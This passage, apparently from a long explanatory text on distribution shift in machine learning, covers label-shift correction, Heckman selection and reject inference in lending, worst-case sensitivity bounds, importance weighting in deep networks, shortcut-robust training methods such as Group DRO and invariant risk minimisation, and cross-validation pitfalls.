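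A small labelled sample from the target population can help with any kind of shift, because it shows how features and classes are related there. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) notes that weighting methods for general shifts typically rely on such a sample. In lending, however, the sample would need to include outcomes for loans the bank refused, and these don't exist because the loans were never made.

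### Changed class frequencies

In label shift, the right weight is q(y)/p(y), the ratio of the class frequencies. The clinic that learned "fever means flu" in winter had flu in half of its patients then and in 5 per cent in summer. To predict the rule's performance in summer, it can give each winter patient with flu a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and every other patient a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The rule was wrong for 20 per cent of patients with flu and 10 per cent of the others, so its weighted error is

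0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.9 × 0.1 = 10.5 per cent.

With the same weights, the rule of never diagnosing flu has an error of 5 per cent, so the clinic could have found the better summer rule from its winter records.

The clinic can also correct the probability for a single patient. In winter, the odds that a feverish patient had flu were 8 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.1/1.9 gives odds of about 0.42 to 1, which is a probability of about 30 per cent.

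The clinic needs to know how common flu is in summer, but it can work this out without diagnosing anyone. If a share π of patients has flu, the share with a fever is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π). If 13.5 per cent of summer patients have a fever, π must be 5 per cent.

This calculation gives the wrong answer if the symptoms change as well. Suppose another summer illness raises the share of feverish patients among those without flu from 10 to 20 per cent. The clinic will then see fever in 23 per cent of its patients and conclude that 18.6 per cent have flu, when the true figure is still 5 per cent.

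### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for cases in which hidden features affect both who enters the sample and what happens to them. It uses two equations. In a lending version, the bank approves an applicant if

a + u > 0,

where a is a score calculated from recorded features and u stands for everything unrecorded that influenced the decision. The outcome, such as the profit on the loan, is

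y = b + v,

where b depends on recorded features and v covers everything else. If u and v are correlated, the approved applicants differ from the rejected ones in v, and a model built from approved loans will be wrong about everyone else.

Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. If u has a standard deviation of 1, v has a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation is ρ, then the average of v among approved applicants with score a is

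ρσ × φ(a)/Φ(a),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a, which is also the chance of approval. The ratio φ/Φ is the average of u among those approved. For applicants with a 90 per cent chance of approval, it is about 0.2. For those with a 10 per cent chance, it is about 1.75, because someone approved against such odds must have had something unrecorded in their favour.

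The method first estimates each applicant's chance of approval from both approved and rejected applications. It then adds φ/Φ as a feature when fitting the outcomes of approved loans. The coefficient on this feature estimates ρσ, and the rest of the fitted equation should describe all applicants.

This method works best if some recorded feature affects approval but not the outcome. Suppose the bank assigns applications at random to strict and lenient officers. If similar applicants do better when a strict officer approved them, the difference must come from the unrecorded qualities that the strict officer demanded. Without such a feature, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions, because the method has to separate the curve φ/Φ from the ordinary effects of the same features, and the curve is nearly straight over much of its range. A small departure from normality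 can then change the answer, and the bank doesn't have the outcomes that could reveal the departure.

### Reject inference

Reject inference is lenders' name for methods that use rejected applications to improve a credit model. The crudest method labels all the rejected applicants as defaulters. Hard cut-off augmentation scores them with a model built from approved loans and labels those above a chosen risk as defaulters. Parcelling sorts the rejected applicants into bands by score and labels a random share of each band as defaulters. The lender can set that share higher than the default rate among approved applicants with similar scores. All these labels come from the old model or from the lender's assumptions, so they contain no new information about how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

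Most studies have tested these methods only on loans that a bank chose to approve, so they cannot show how well the methods work on applicants the bank rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues could test them better because the lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. They measured the share of bad loans that each model would let through if the lender approved the 20 to 40 per cent of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

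| How the model treats rejected applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Labels them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 23.8% |
| Importance weighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

The last method, their own, labels only selected rejected applicants, and the selection step contributed most of the improvement. It would prevent about 18 bad loans in every 1,000 compared with ignoring rejected applicants. The Heckman model's gain is smaller than the standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A version for yes/no outcomes, which also assumes normal distributions, did much worse, at 30.2 per cent.

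Heckman's method may have had little to correct here, because Monedo approved loans automatically from recorded features. In a simulation in which a hidden feature overrode some decisions, the Heckman model outperformed the new method once overrides affected more than 20 per cent of applications. A bank whose staff often overrule the score might therefore benefit more from Heckman's method.

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has only "modest potential" and that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate models. In one simulation, testing a model on previously approved applicants suggested that 1.4 per cent of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was 21 per cent. With Monedo's data, estimates of a model's AUC that ignored rejected applicants were typically off by 0.12. Importance weighting did no better, perhaps because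 no approved applicants could stand in for some of the rejected ones.

Their alternative gives each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an estimated probability of default, calculates the AUC for all applicants together, and averages the results over many repetitions. This reduced the typical error to 0.01. They estimate that using the method to decide how many applicants to approve would raise profit by about 8 per cent. The random outcomes depend on an existing model's estimates, so the method could do worse where those estimates are poor. In simulations, however, it beat ignoring rejected applicants even when the estimates were badly corrupted.

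*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that no empirical study of augmentation, a simple form of reject inference, had found a significant improvement. A more recent study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, described in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), found that repeatedly retraining a model with such methods can raise its accuracy while its recall, the share of actual defaulters it catches, falls sharply. This can happen because defaults are rare, so a model that misses most of them can still classify most borrowers correctly.

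*The price of a weak shadow variable* also re-examines a correction that its author helped apply to a German bank's records in 2013. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The new analysis reproduces the old results but concludes that even an unlimited number of such records would not determine the selection effect that the method was supposed to correct.

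### How strong could the hidden selection be?

From the German bank's records alone, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 per cent, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61 per cent, if none would have. Narrower limits require an assumption about how strongly hidden features affected inclusion in the sample.

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, express this assumption as a number, Γ (gamma), of at least 1. Recorded features may change a case's chance of inclusion by any amount, but among cases with the same recorded features, the chance for those with a given outcome must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the average. If Γ is 1, inclusion depends only on recorded features, and ordinary importance weighting is enough.

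In the example of young and old people, setting Γ to 2 means that the true error rate in each group could be anywhere from half to twice the observed rate. The target error then lies between 8.75 and 35 per cent. This range includes the true error of 25.6 per cent in the version with hidden selection, where weighting alone gave an estimate of 17.5 per cent.

Sahoo and colleagues look for the rule with the lowest loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, in the worst case that Γ allows. Suppose two-thirds of the recorded outcomes for some kind of case are +4 and one-third are −4. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean outcome, 1.33. If Γ is 1.25, the −4 outcomes could make up as much as 42 per cent of such cases in the population, and the prediction with the lowest worst-case error falls to 0.67. If Γ is 1.5, they could make up half, and that prediction falls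 to 0.

At worst, the sample underrepresents the cases with the highest losses. If Γ is 2, for instance, then among cases with the same features, the third with the highest losses counts double and the rest count half. Sahoo and colleagues train two neural networks together. One makes predictions, and the other estimates, for each set of features, the loss above which a case gets the higher weight.

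They tested the method on two US health surveys from 2021. The learning cases came from the Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey, which had more than a million responses but a response rate of only 2 to 10 per cent. The target cases came from a telephone survey with 423,807 responses and a response rate of 44 per cent. The task was to predict a score for anxiety and depression from 44 features, such as age, income and the unemployment rate in the person's state.

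As Γ rose, predictions got worse for people in the online survey. For people in the telephone survey, they got better up to a certain value of Γ and then got worse. The method therefore helped correct for a real difference between samples, but someone with only the online survey could not have known which value of Γ to choose.

The test is also indirect, because the telephone survey did not measure the score itself. The experimenters estimated it from a related question, using a formula from an earlier survey. More than half of the people contacted by telephone did not respond, and people may describe their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a web form.

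Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*, apply a similar idea to rules that decide whom to treat. They assume that each person's odds of entering the data differ from the odds for the population as a whole by at most a factor of Γ. This limit therefore covers recorded and unrecorded features together.

In a simulation, people a treatment would help were much more likely to enter the learning set than people it would harm, so a standard method would tend to recommend the treatment too often. The worst-case method reduced regret, the gap between a rule's results and the best achievable, by up to 40 per cent in the target population.

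The improvement was greatest when Γ was set to 8, which Hatt and colleagues say was its true value. However, their selection formula gives people chances of entry ranging from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent, so by their definition the true Γ must be at least 39. The simulation shows that caution can help, but not that it helps most when Γ matches the true strength of the selection.

They also applied the method to a trial of HIV drugs in which only 5.8 per cent of patients were women and the treatment appeared to help women less than men. As Γ rose, the worst-case rule assigned treatment to fewer patients. This seems sensible, but nobody knows whether the rule would have done better in the full population. The trial recorded each patient's sex, so importance weighting could have corrected that imbalance directly.

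### Choosing the training cases by design

Analysts don't have to guess how a sample was selected if they control the selection. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, start from the practice of statistical agencies, which draw samples from a list of the whole population and know each member's probability of being selected. The paper adds a second random draw that splits the sample into training cases and held-out cases.

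The draw of the sample and the draw of training cases from it must together satisfy a condition called representative training. For any member of the population who is not a training case, the average prediction over all possible draws must be the same whether that member is a held-out case or outside the sample. Drawing both the sample and the training cases completely at random satisfies this condition for any learning method.

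The analyst can then use errors on held-out cases to estimate errors on the rest of the population. If a member had a 1 in 10 chance of entering the sample, its result also represents nine members outside it, so it gets a weight of 9. The analyst can use the weighted errors to estimate accuracy, and can subtract their average from the predictions so that they add up to the right total. This doesn't require a correct model of how features relate to classes, because it uses only the sampling probabilities, which the analyst chose.

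To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues treated 10,000 satellite images as a population and repeatedly drew samples of 200. They estimated what share of the images showed coffee fields with a method that compares each image with the five most similar ones in the training set. With one set of features, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 1.8 percentage points on average. The correction reduced this bias to 0.1 points, but accuracy on individual images fell from 94.4 to 92.2 per cent. The estimate of that accuracy from held-out cases was almost exactly right, at 92.3 per cent.

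Accuracy fell because the correction adds the same amount to every predicted probability, which can push some of them above 1 or below 0. Limiting these to the range from 0 to 1 loses information. With a better set of features, accuracy fell only from 98.9 to 98.7 per cent. An agency that wants the total area of coffee fields might accept the lower accuracy, but a buyer who wants to find individual fields might not.

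The guarantee depends on getting the cases that the random draw selected. If half of the people in a sample refuse to answer, people's chances of inclusion are no longer those set by the design, and the analyst must again make assumptions about hidden selection. The guarantee also covers only the population on the list, not next year's population.

### Weighting in large neural networks

Weights matter in training when a rule can't fit every case, because they affect which cases it gets wrong. They don't have this effect on a large neural network that fits every case, since its weighted in-sample error is zero whatever the weights are.

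Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still affect what such a network learns. They trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected how many new pictures the networks classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. The result was similar when 5 per cent of the training pictures had wrong labels.

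The loss function that training usually minimises explains much of this. Once a network classifies a case correctly, the loss on that case is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class leads. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This is a large change when margins are small. But a network that fits every case can keep lowering its loss by increasing its margins, and the 5.5 eventually becomes negligible.

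Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this result for flat boundaries. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, training moves towards the one that is farthest from the nearest cases on both sides. Weights change how fast training approaches that boundary, but not which boundary it approaches. If no flat boundary can separate the classes, the weights do change the final rule.

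In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this simply. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not move a boundary that depends only on where the points are. Removing points can move it, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that leaving out cases from one class did change the networks' answers. But this wastes data, since balancing the groups in the example with 80 young and 20 old people would mean discarding 60 of the young.

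Wang and colleagues blame the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly as the margin m grows, such as 1/m. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes. In their experiments, this improved accuracy on the target cases by up to 9 per cent compared with weighting the usual loss.

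But their theory calls for surprisingly large weights. In the case they analyse, if one class is ten times as common as the other in the learning set but the two are equally common in the target population, the rare class should get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. With such weights, the weighted loss no longer estimates the loss in the target population, although estimating it was the original reason for weighting.

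Developers can also stop training before the weights lose their effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of the others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until about step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Stopping between step 70 and step 183 would therefore give a much better result for the rare digits with weights than without.

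How long the effect lasts depends on the task. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, while in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to stabilize. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore stop while the weights still have an effect. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalizing large adjustable numbers in the network preserved some of the effect, but the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the difference between the populations.

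Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this approach when the layer has too few adjustable numbers to fit every case. The layer must then get some cases wrong, so the weights still influence which ones. These difficulties don't arise when weights are used to test a finished network on held-out cases, because the network is then fixed and the original derivation applies.

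## Can a rule be trained to survive a shift nobody has measured?

Importance weighting requires some knowledge of how the target population differs from the learning set. Often the maker of a rule expects a difference but does not know its size or which features it will affect. Several families of training methods aim to produce rules that still work after such a shift.

None of these methods can work from a single pool of labelled cases alone. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a learning set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A rule that uses the landscape may fit these pictures about as well as one that uses the animal. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same learning set but differ in which feature will keep its link to the class. Each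 method therefore adds some information about what may change, and the methods differ mainly in what information they add.

### Minimising error in the worst-served group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the developer suspects a shortcut and can sort the learning set by it. They made a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups.

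Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the whole learning set. Worst-group training, or Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), instead looks for the rule f that achieves

min over f of [ max over g of E_g( ℓ(f(x), y) ) ],

where g runs over the groups, ℓ is the loss on a case and E_g is the average within group g. In words, it makes the highest group loss as low as possible.

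The developer doesn't need to know the proportions of the groups in the target population. In any mixture of the same groups, the rule's overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the error in the worst group. The argument does not cover a group missing from the learning set, such as birds photographed on snow.

Worst-group training did little by itself in two of three tests. Like importance weights, it may have little effect on a large network that fits every learning case. It helped reliably only when Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights, which kept the network from fitting every case.

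| Accuracy in the worst group, new cases | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour of celebrities (shortcut: gender) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other (shortcut: words such as "never") | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Without the new objective, early stopping lowered the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 6.7 per cent. A network that cannot fit every case has to get some wrong, and ordinary training tends to leave the errors in the rare group because they add little to the average loss. The gains in the last column came with a drop of one to four percentage points in average accuracy.

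### Looking for a link that holds in every source

Developers can use invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, without identifying the shortcut. The method assumes that the learning set comes from several sources, such as hospitals or years, and that the developer has recorded the source of each case. It also assumes that the useful features have the same link to the class in every source, while the shortcut's link varies.

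Let Φ be a function that turns the raw features of a case into new ones, let w be a classifier that uses the new features, and let R_e be the average loss in source e. The method seeks

min over Φ and w of Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every source e.

It looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every source, and among these it favors those that predict the class well.

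This is hard to compute, so the practical version lets Φ produce the final score and minimises

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here w is a number that multiplies the score. If the slope is not zero in some source, scaling the scores up or down would reduce the loss there, so the rule is not the best one for that source. λ determines how heavily a nonzero slope counts.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on telling low handwritten digits from high ones in coloured pictures. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit gave the right class only 75 per cent of the time. Colour gave the right class for 80 per cent of pictures in one source, 90 per cent in a second and 10 per cent in the target. A rule that uses only colour has its lowest loss when its score is the logarithm of the odds, which is ln 4 = 1.39 in the first source and ln 9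 = 2.20 in the second, so no single score makes the slope of the loss zero in both. A rule based on shape avoids the penalty because its best score is ln 3 = 1.10 in both sources.

A network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 87.4 per cent of pictures from the two sources and 17.1 per cent of those from the target. A network trained with the penalty correctly classified 70.8 per cent and 66.9 per cent. A network that saw the pictures in grey, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0 per cent on the target.

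Minimising the loss in the worse of the two sources would not have worked here. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the two losses. Colour is a better predictor than shape in both sources, so it is also better in every weighted average of them.

For linear rules, the theoretical guarantee requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different sources, where d is the number of raw features and r is the number of independent dimensions that Φ keeps. With 100 features and 10 dimensions, that is 100 sources. Two sources were enough in the digit experiment, but Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for non-linear rules. Splitting one data set at random does not create useful sources, because the shortcut is equally reliable in both halves.

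### Retraining only the last layer

Worst-group training and invariant risk minimisation both change how the whole network learns. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, retrains only the last layer. The method assumes that an ordinary network has learned to detect the right features as well as the shortcut, and that only its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The developer collects a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group and uses it for the retraining.

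This takes little computation and requires group labels only for the small set. But the smallest group limits the size of that set. If a developer has only eight images of waterbirds on land, a balanced set of four groups can contain only 32 images. The images should also be new to the network, because if it has memorised them, it makes no errors on them for the last layer to learn from.

### Training several rules and choosing later

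In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) postpone the choice between rules until after training. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, each acting as a separate rule. Every rule must fit the learning set, and training penalises dependence between the rules' predictions on unlabelled target cases. For the cows and camels, one rule might use the animal and the other the landscape. The developer then labels a few target cases on which the rules disagree, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the rule that gets the most right.

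DivDis penalises dependence between rules instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a rule that always gives the opposite answer to another uses the same feature. But if every cow in the target stood in a desert and every camel in a pasture, the animal rule and the landscape rule would always disagree, and the penalty would be as high as if they always agreed. The method therefore suits targets in which the two features vary separately.

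Choosing between two trained rules takes few labels, because their target errors can differ only through the cases on which they disagree. If the better rule is right on 80 per cent of those cases, then labelling three of them at random and choosing the rule that gets most of them right will select the better rule 90 per cent of the time. With 15 labels, it will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. In tests where the shortcut matched the class in every learning case, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128. However, the labels can only select among the rules the network has learned, which may not include the right one.

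### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

The first large comparison was discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, including Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. They used seven collections of images, each with several sources, and hid one source at a time as the target. When they chose each method's settings using held-out cases from the learning sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on the hidden sources, compared with 67.2 for the best alternative, 66.0 for invariant risk minimisation and 65.5 for Group DRO. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however they chose the settings.

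Their results for the coloured digits show how much the choice of settings matters.

| How the experimenters chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the learning sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out one learning source at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out cases from the target | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures average three tests, only one of which holds out the source where the link with colour is reversed, so they cannot be compared with the 17.1 and 66.9 per cent above. The method had a clear advantage only when the experimenters could consult labelled target cases. In the original experiment, the rule that relied on colour scored 87 per cent in the learning sources, while the rule that did better in the target scored 71. A developer who used the learning-source scores to choose λ would therefore have set it close to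 zero, which switches the method off.

The comparison also put Group DRO at a disadvantage, because its groups were whole sources, and knowing which collection a picture came from doesn't reveal which pictures contradict the shortcut. Methods that have this information do better, as *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports for Waterbirds and two other collections in which an object's setting can mislead.

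| Accuracy in the worst group | Group labels used | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Learning set and held-out cases | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out cases only | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |

The gains on Waterbirds are large. Group DRO's gain on NICO++ is smaller than the variation between runs.

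Delzer and Bender made the task harder, and more like medical research, by giving the methods very few cases. In eight of their nine data sets, the learning set had 800 images, only eight of them from the smallest group. In those data sets, only two more images from that group were available for choosing settings. Delzer and Bender started with a network that already relied on the shortcut and tried to correct it. The results below are averaged over the nine data sets.

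| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than in the other comparison, probably because Delzer and Bender built the balanced set from learning cases, which the network usually classified perfectly already. On the ninth data set, pictures of ovarian follicles, the balanced set had 93 images per group, and retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent.

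The most successful method edits each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the image's true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image is added to the learning set with its original label. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher in this study was another network, used as a stand-in for a human expert. It was trained on balanced data, so it supplied the knowledge that the biased learning set lacked. Even so, the method did not improve mean accuracy on one set of tissue images, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent.

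Two images are also too few for choosing settings. A rule that is right for half of a group will classify both correctly a quarter of the time, while a rule that is right for 80 per cent of the group will miss at least one 36 per cent of the time. The program that Delzer and Bender used to replace the missing group labels was unreliable. It sorts images by which parts influenced the network's answer, and it gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. In a fifth data set, only 20 per cent of the images it placed in one of the small groups belonged there.

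The methods therefore depend on different kinds of outside knowledge:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for choosing settings or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every learning case | Labelled cases from every group |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of every learning case | Labelled target cases, in the test where it clearly won |
| Last-layer retraining | A balanced set with known groups | Labelled cases from every group |
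| DivDis | Unlabelled target cases | A few labelled target cases |

Lee and colleagues report that DivDis improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by over 15 per cent without using group labels to choose settings. DivDis is more useful than Group DRO to a developer who can obtain target cases but doesn't know the shortcut. A developer who knows the shortcut and has a few dozen cases that contradict it could start with last-layer retraining, which takes little compute.

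### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these tests involve a single known shortcut, but real learning sets can contain several. Alavi analyses what happens when a developer removes only some of them, for instance by replacing the backgrounds of images. In a simple linear model, each feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right class. Suppose the animal counts for 4, the background for 5 and a watermark for 3. When the background points to the wrong class but the watermark points to the right one, the total is 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, and the rule is correct. If the developer removes the watermark's influence, the total becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and the rule now gets these cases wrong.

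Removing the background instead would have been enough, because the animal outweighs the watermark. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, where all the shortcuts mislead, though it can in other groups. Tests with neural networks on images showed the same pattern.

Automatic editing may also change the animal when it is meant to change only the background, while the label stays the same. In one simulation, a single such mistake among 1,000 otherwise perfect cases reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero, although penalising large weights made the rule less fragile. Alavi also tested a program that uses a network's mistakes to propose edits. On Waterbirds and another benchmark, it beat the methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library of exact edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it beat ordinary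 training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

### An experiment in which balanced data did worse

Last-layer retraining follows the common advice to balance the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that balance was the worst setting for some networks. They trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in the learning set, then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences for which it was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which a network got every test sequence right at some point in training. The "heads" are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a sequence.

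| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that a network first learns the shortcut, after which the cases that fit it produce almost no error and the remaining cases dominate training. At the 90 per cent setting, the remaining cases had about 9 to 17 times as much influence on the network's weights as the cases that fit the shortcut. A two-layer network may be able to reorganise around the sum in response, while a one-layer network usually stays with the shortcut. The measurements fit this account, but the experimenters did not intervene on the process to test whether it causes the improvement.

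A version with three classes gave a similar result. The task was to find the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder of the first number. The larger network succeeded in 0 per cent of runs when the shortcut was right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, but in 93 per cent when it was right 15 per cent of the time and 90 per cent when it was right half the time. Success seems to depend on the shortcut carrying some information, even if it is usually wrong.

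The shortcut was useless in the balanced data, so the networks probably failed there because the right rule was hard to learn. Knowing four of the five numbers does not help at all in telling whether their sum is odd, so a network can't approach the rule by small improvements. An informative shortcut may have given training a starting point. Recognising a bird is different, because even a partial description of its shape helps. In the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues, the learning set with equal disease rates at both hospitals gave the best results at a third.

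With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network reached a perfect score at the 90 per cent setting, but 15 of them later went back to relying on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang did not test Group DRO or any other reweighting method. Their result is a good reason to compare several degrees of balance on a difficult task, but it does not disprove the gains on Waterbirds.

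### Broader pretraining and more varied sources

Another approach is pretraining, which means starting from a network that has already learned from a large general collection. This often raises accuracy in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In the tests by D'Amour and colleagues, the network with broader pretraining lost less accuracy on objects in varied settings than the standard one, but it was also larger, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. On the wildlife photographs in WILDS, broader pretraining raised accuracy in both conditions but barely narrowed the gap between them.

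Pretraining doesn't prevent a network from picking up a new shortcut during later training. The ordinary networks in the comparison by Yadav and colleagues had already learned from ImageNet's photographs, yet on Waterbirds they classified 91.6 per cent of images correctly on average and only 70.8 per cent in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found the same with BERT, which had learned from a large body of text before they trained it to compare sentences. Its accuracy was 17 points lower in the worst group than on average. The success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds suggests that the pretrained network could already detect both the bird and the background. The skewed learning set then determined how much weight each received.

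More varied learning cases address this more directly if the variety breaks the link between the shortcut and the class. In the coloured digits, colour is right for 80 and 90 per cent of pictures in the two sources. Adding a third source of the same size in which colour is right for 10 per cent would lower its average to 60 per cent, below the 75 per cent for shape. A learner limited to one feature would then choose shape without any special objective. An equally large third source at 85 per cent would leave colour ahead. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' networks came to rely on a shortcut when data were added from a second hospital whose pneumonia rate differed from the first's.

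Developers can also create variety artificially. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe random changes to training images, such as altered colours, as a way to remove features, which helps if those features would mislead the network. They suspect that these changes, together with a larger network and careful tuning, explain why their ordinary training beat earlier published results for specialised methods. Yadav and colleagues used an image generator to place each object in four new settings, then trained the network to represent all versions of an object alike. Combined with Group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift to 81.7 per cent, nearly nine points above last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds and NICO++, the two methods performed almost equally well. The generator changed only the background, so it would not help against a shortcut in the object itself, such as the size of the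 follicles in Delzer and Bender's study.

Collecting data from more sources cannot protect a rule against every shift. If a shortcut works equally well in every source, neither ordinary training nor invariant risk minimisation can distinguish it from a stable feature. The link between the right features and the class can also change. If hospitals adopt a stricter definition of sepsis next year, records made under the old definition will all support the old rule, even if they come from a thousand hospitals.

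## How can a rule be tested before it is trusted?

No training method protects a rule against every shift, so people need to test a rule before they use it. A test can reveal only the errors that the rule makes on the test cases. Testing a rule on cases held back from the learning set can reveal overfitting, but revealing a shortcut requires cases in which the shortcut fails.

### Held-out cases and cross-validation

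The simplest way to test a rule is to divide the cases at random before building it. Simon describes an international study of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, that did this. The researchers tried several kinds of rule on two-thirds of their samples. They looked at the remaining third only after agreeing on one complete rule, and they did not change the rule afterwards, so the calculation for a rule fixed in advance applies to their result.

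When there are few cases, setting aside a third of them for testing can leave too few to learn from. Cross-validation uses every case for both learning and testing. In its leave-one-out form, an analyst with 60 cases builds 60 rules, each from 59 cases, and tests each rule on the missing case. The rule the analyst will use is built from all 60 cases, so the result describes the procedure for making rules, not that particular rule. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found leave-one-out estimates highly variable and recommended leaving out a tenth of the cases at a time, which gives steadier estimates with slightly more bias.

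Testing a rule on cases held out from the learning set estimates its error for new cases from the same source. The split must keep all of a patient's records on the same side. If four of a patient's five scans are in the learning set and the fifth is in the test set, the rule can classify the fifth by recognising the patient.

### Choosing features before the split

The analyst has to repeat every step that uses the classes, including the choice of features. Simon's simulation showed the danger of first choosing genes using all the samples, and Ambroise and McLachlan measured the effect in two well-known real data sets.

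| Data | Error when all samples helped choose the genes | Error when each round chose its own genes |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tumours and normal tissue (62 samples, 2,000 genes) | 6.5% | About 15% |
| Two kinds of leukaemia (72 samples, 7,129 genes) | 0% | About 5% |

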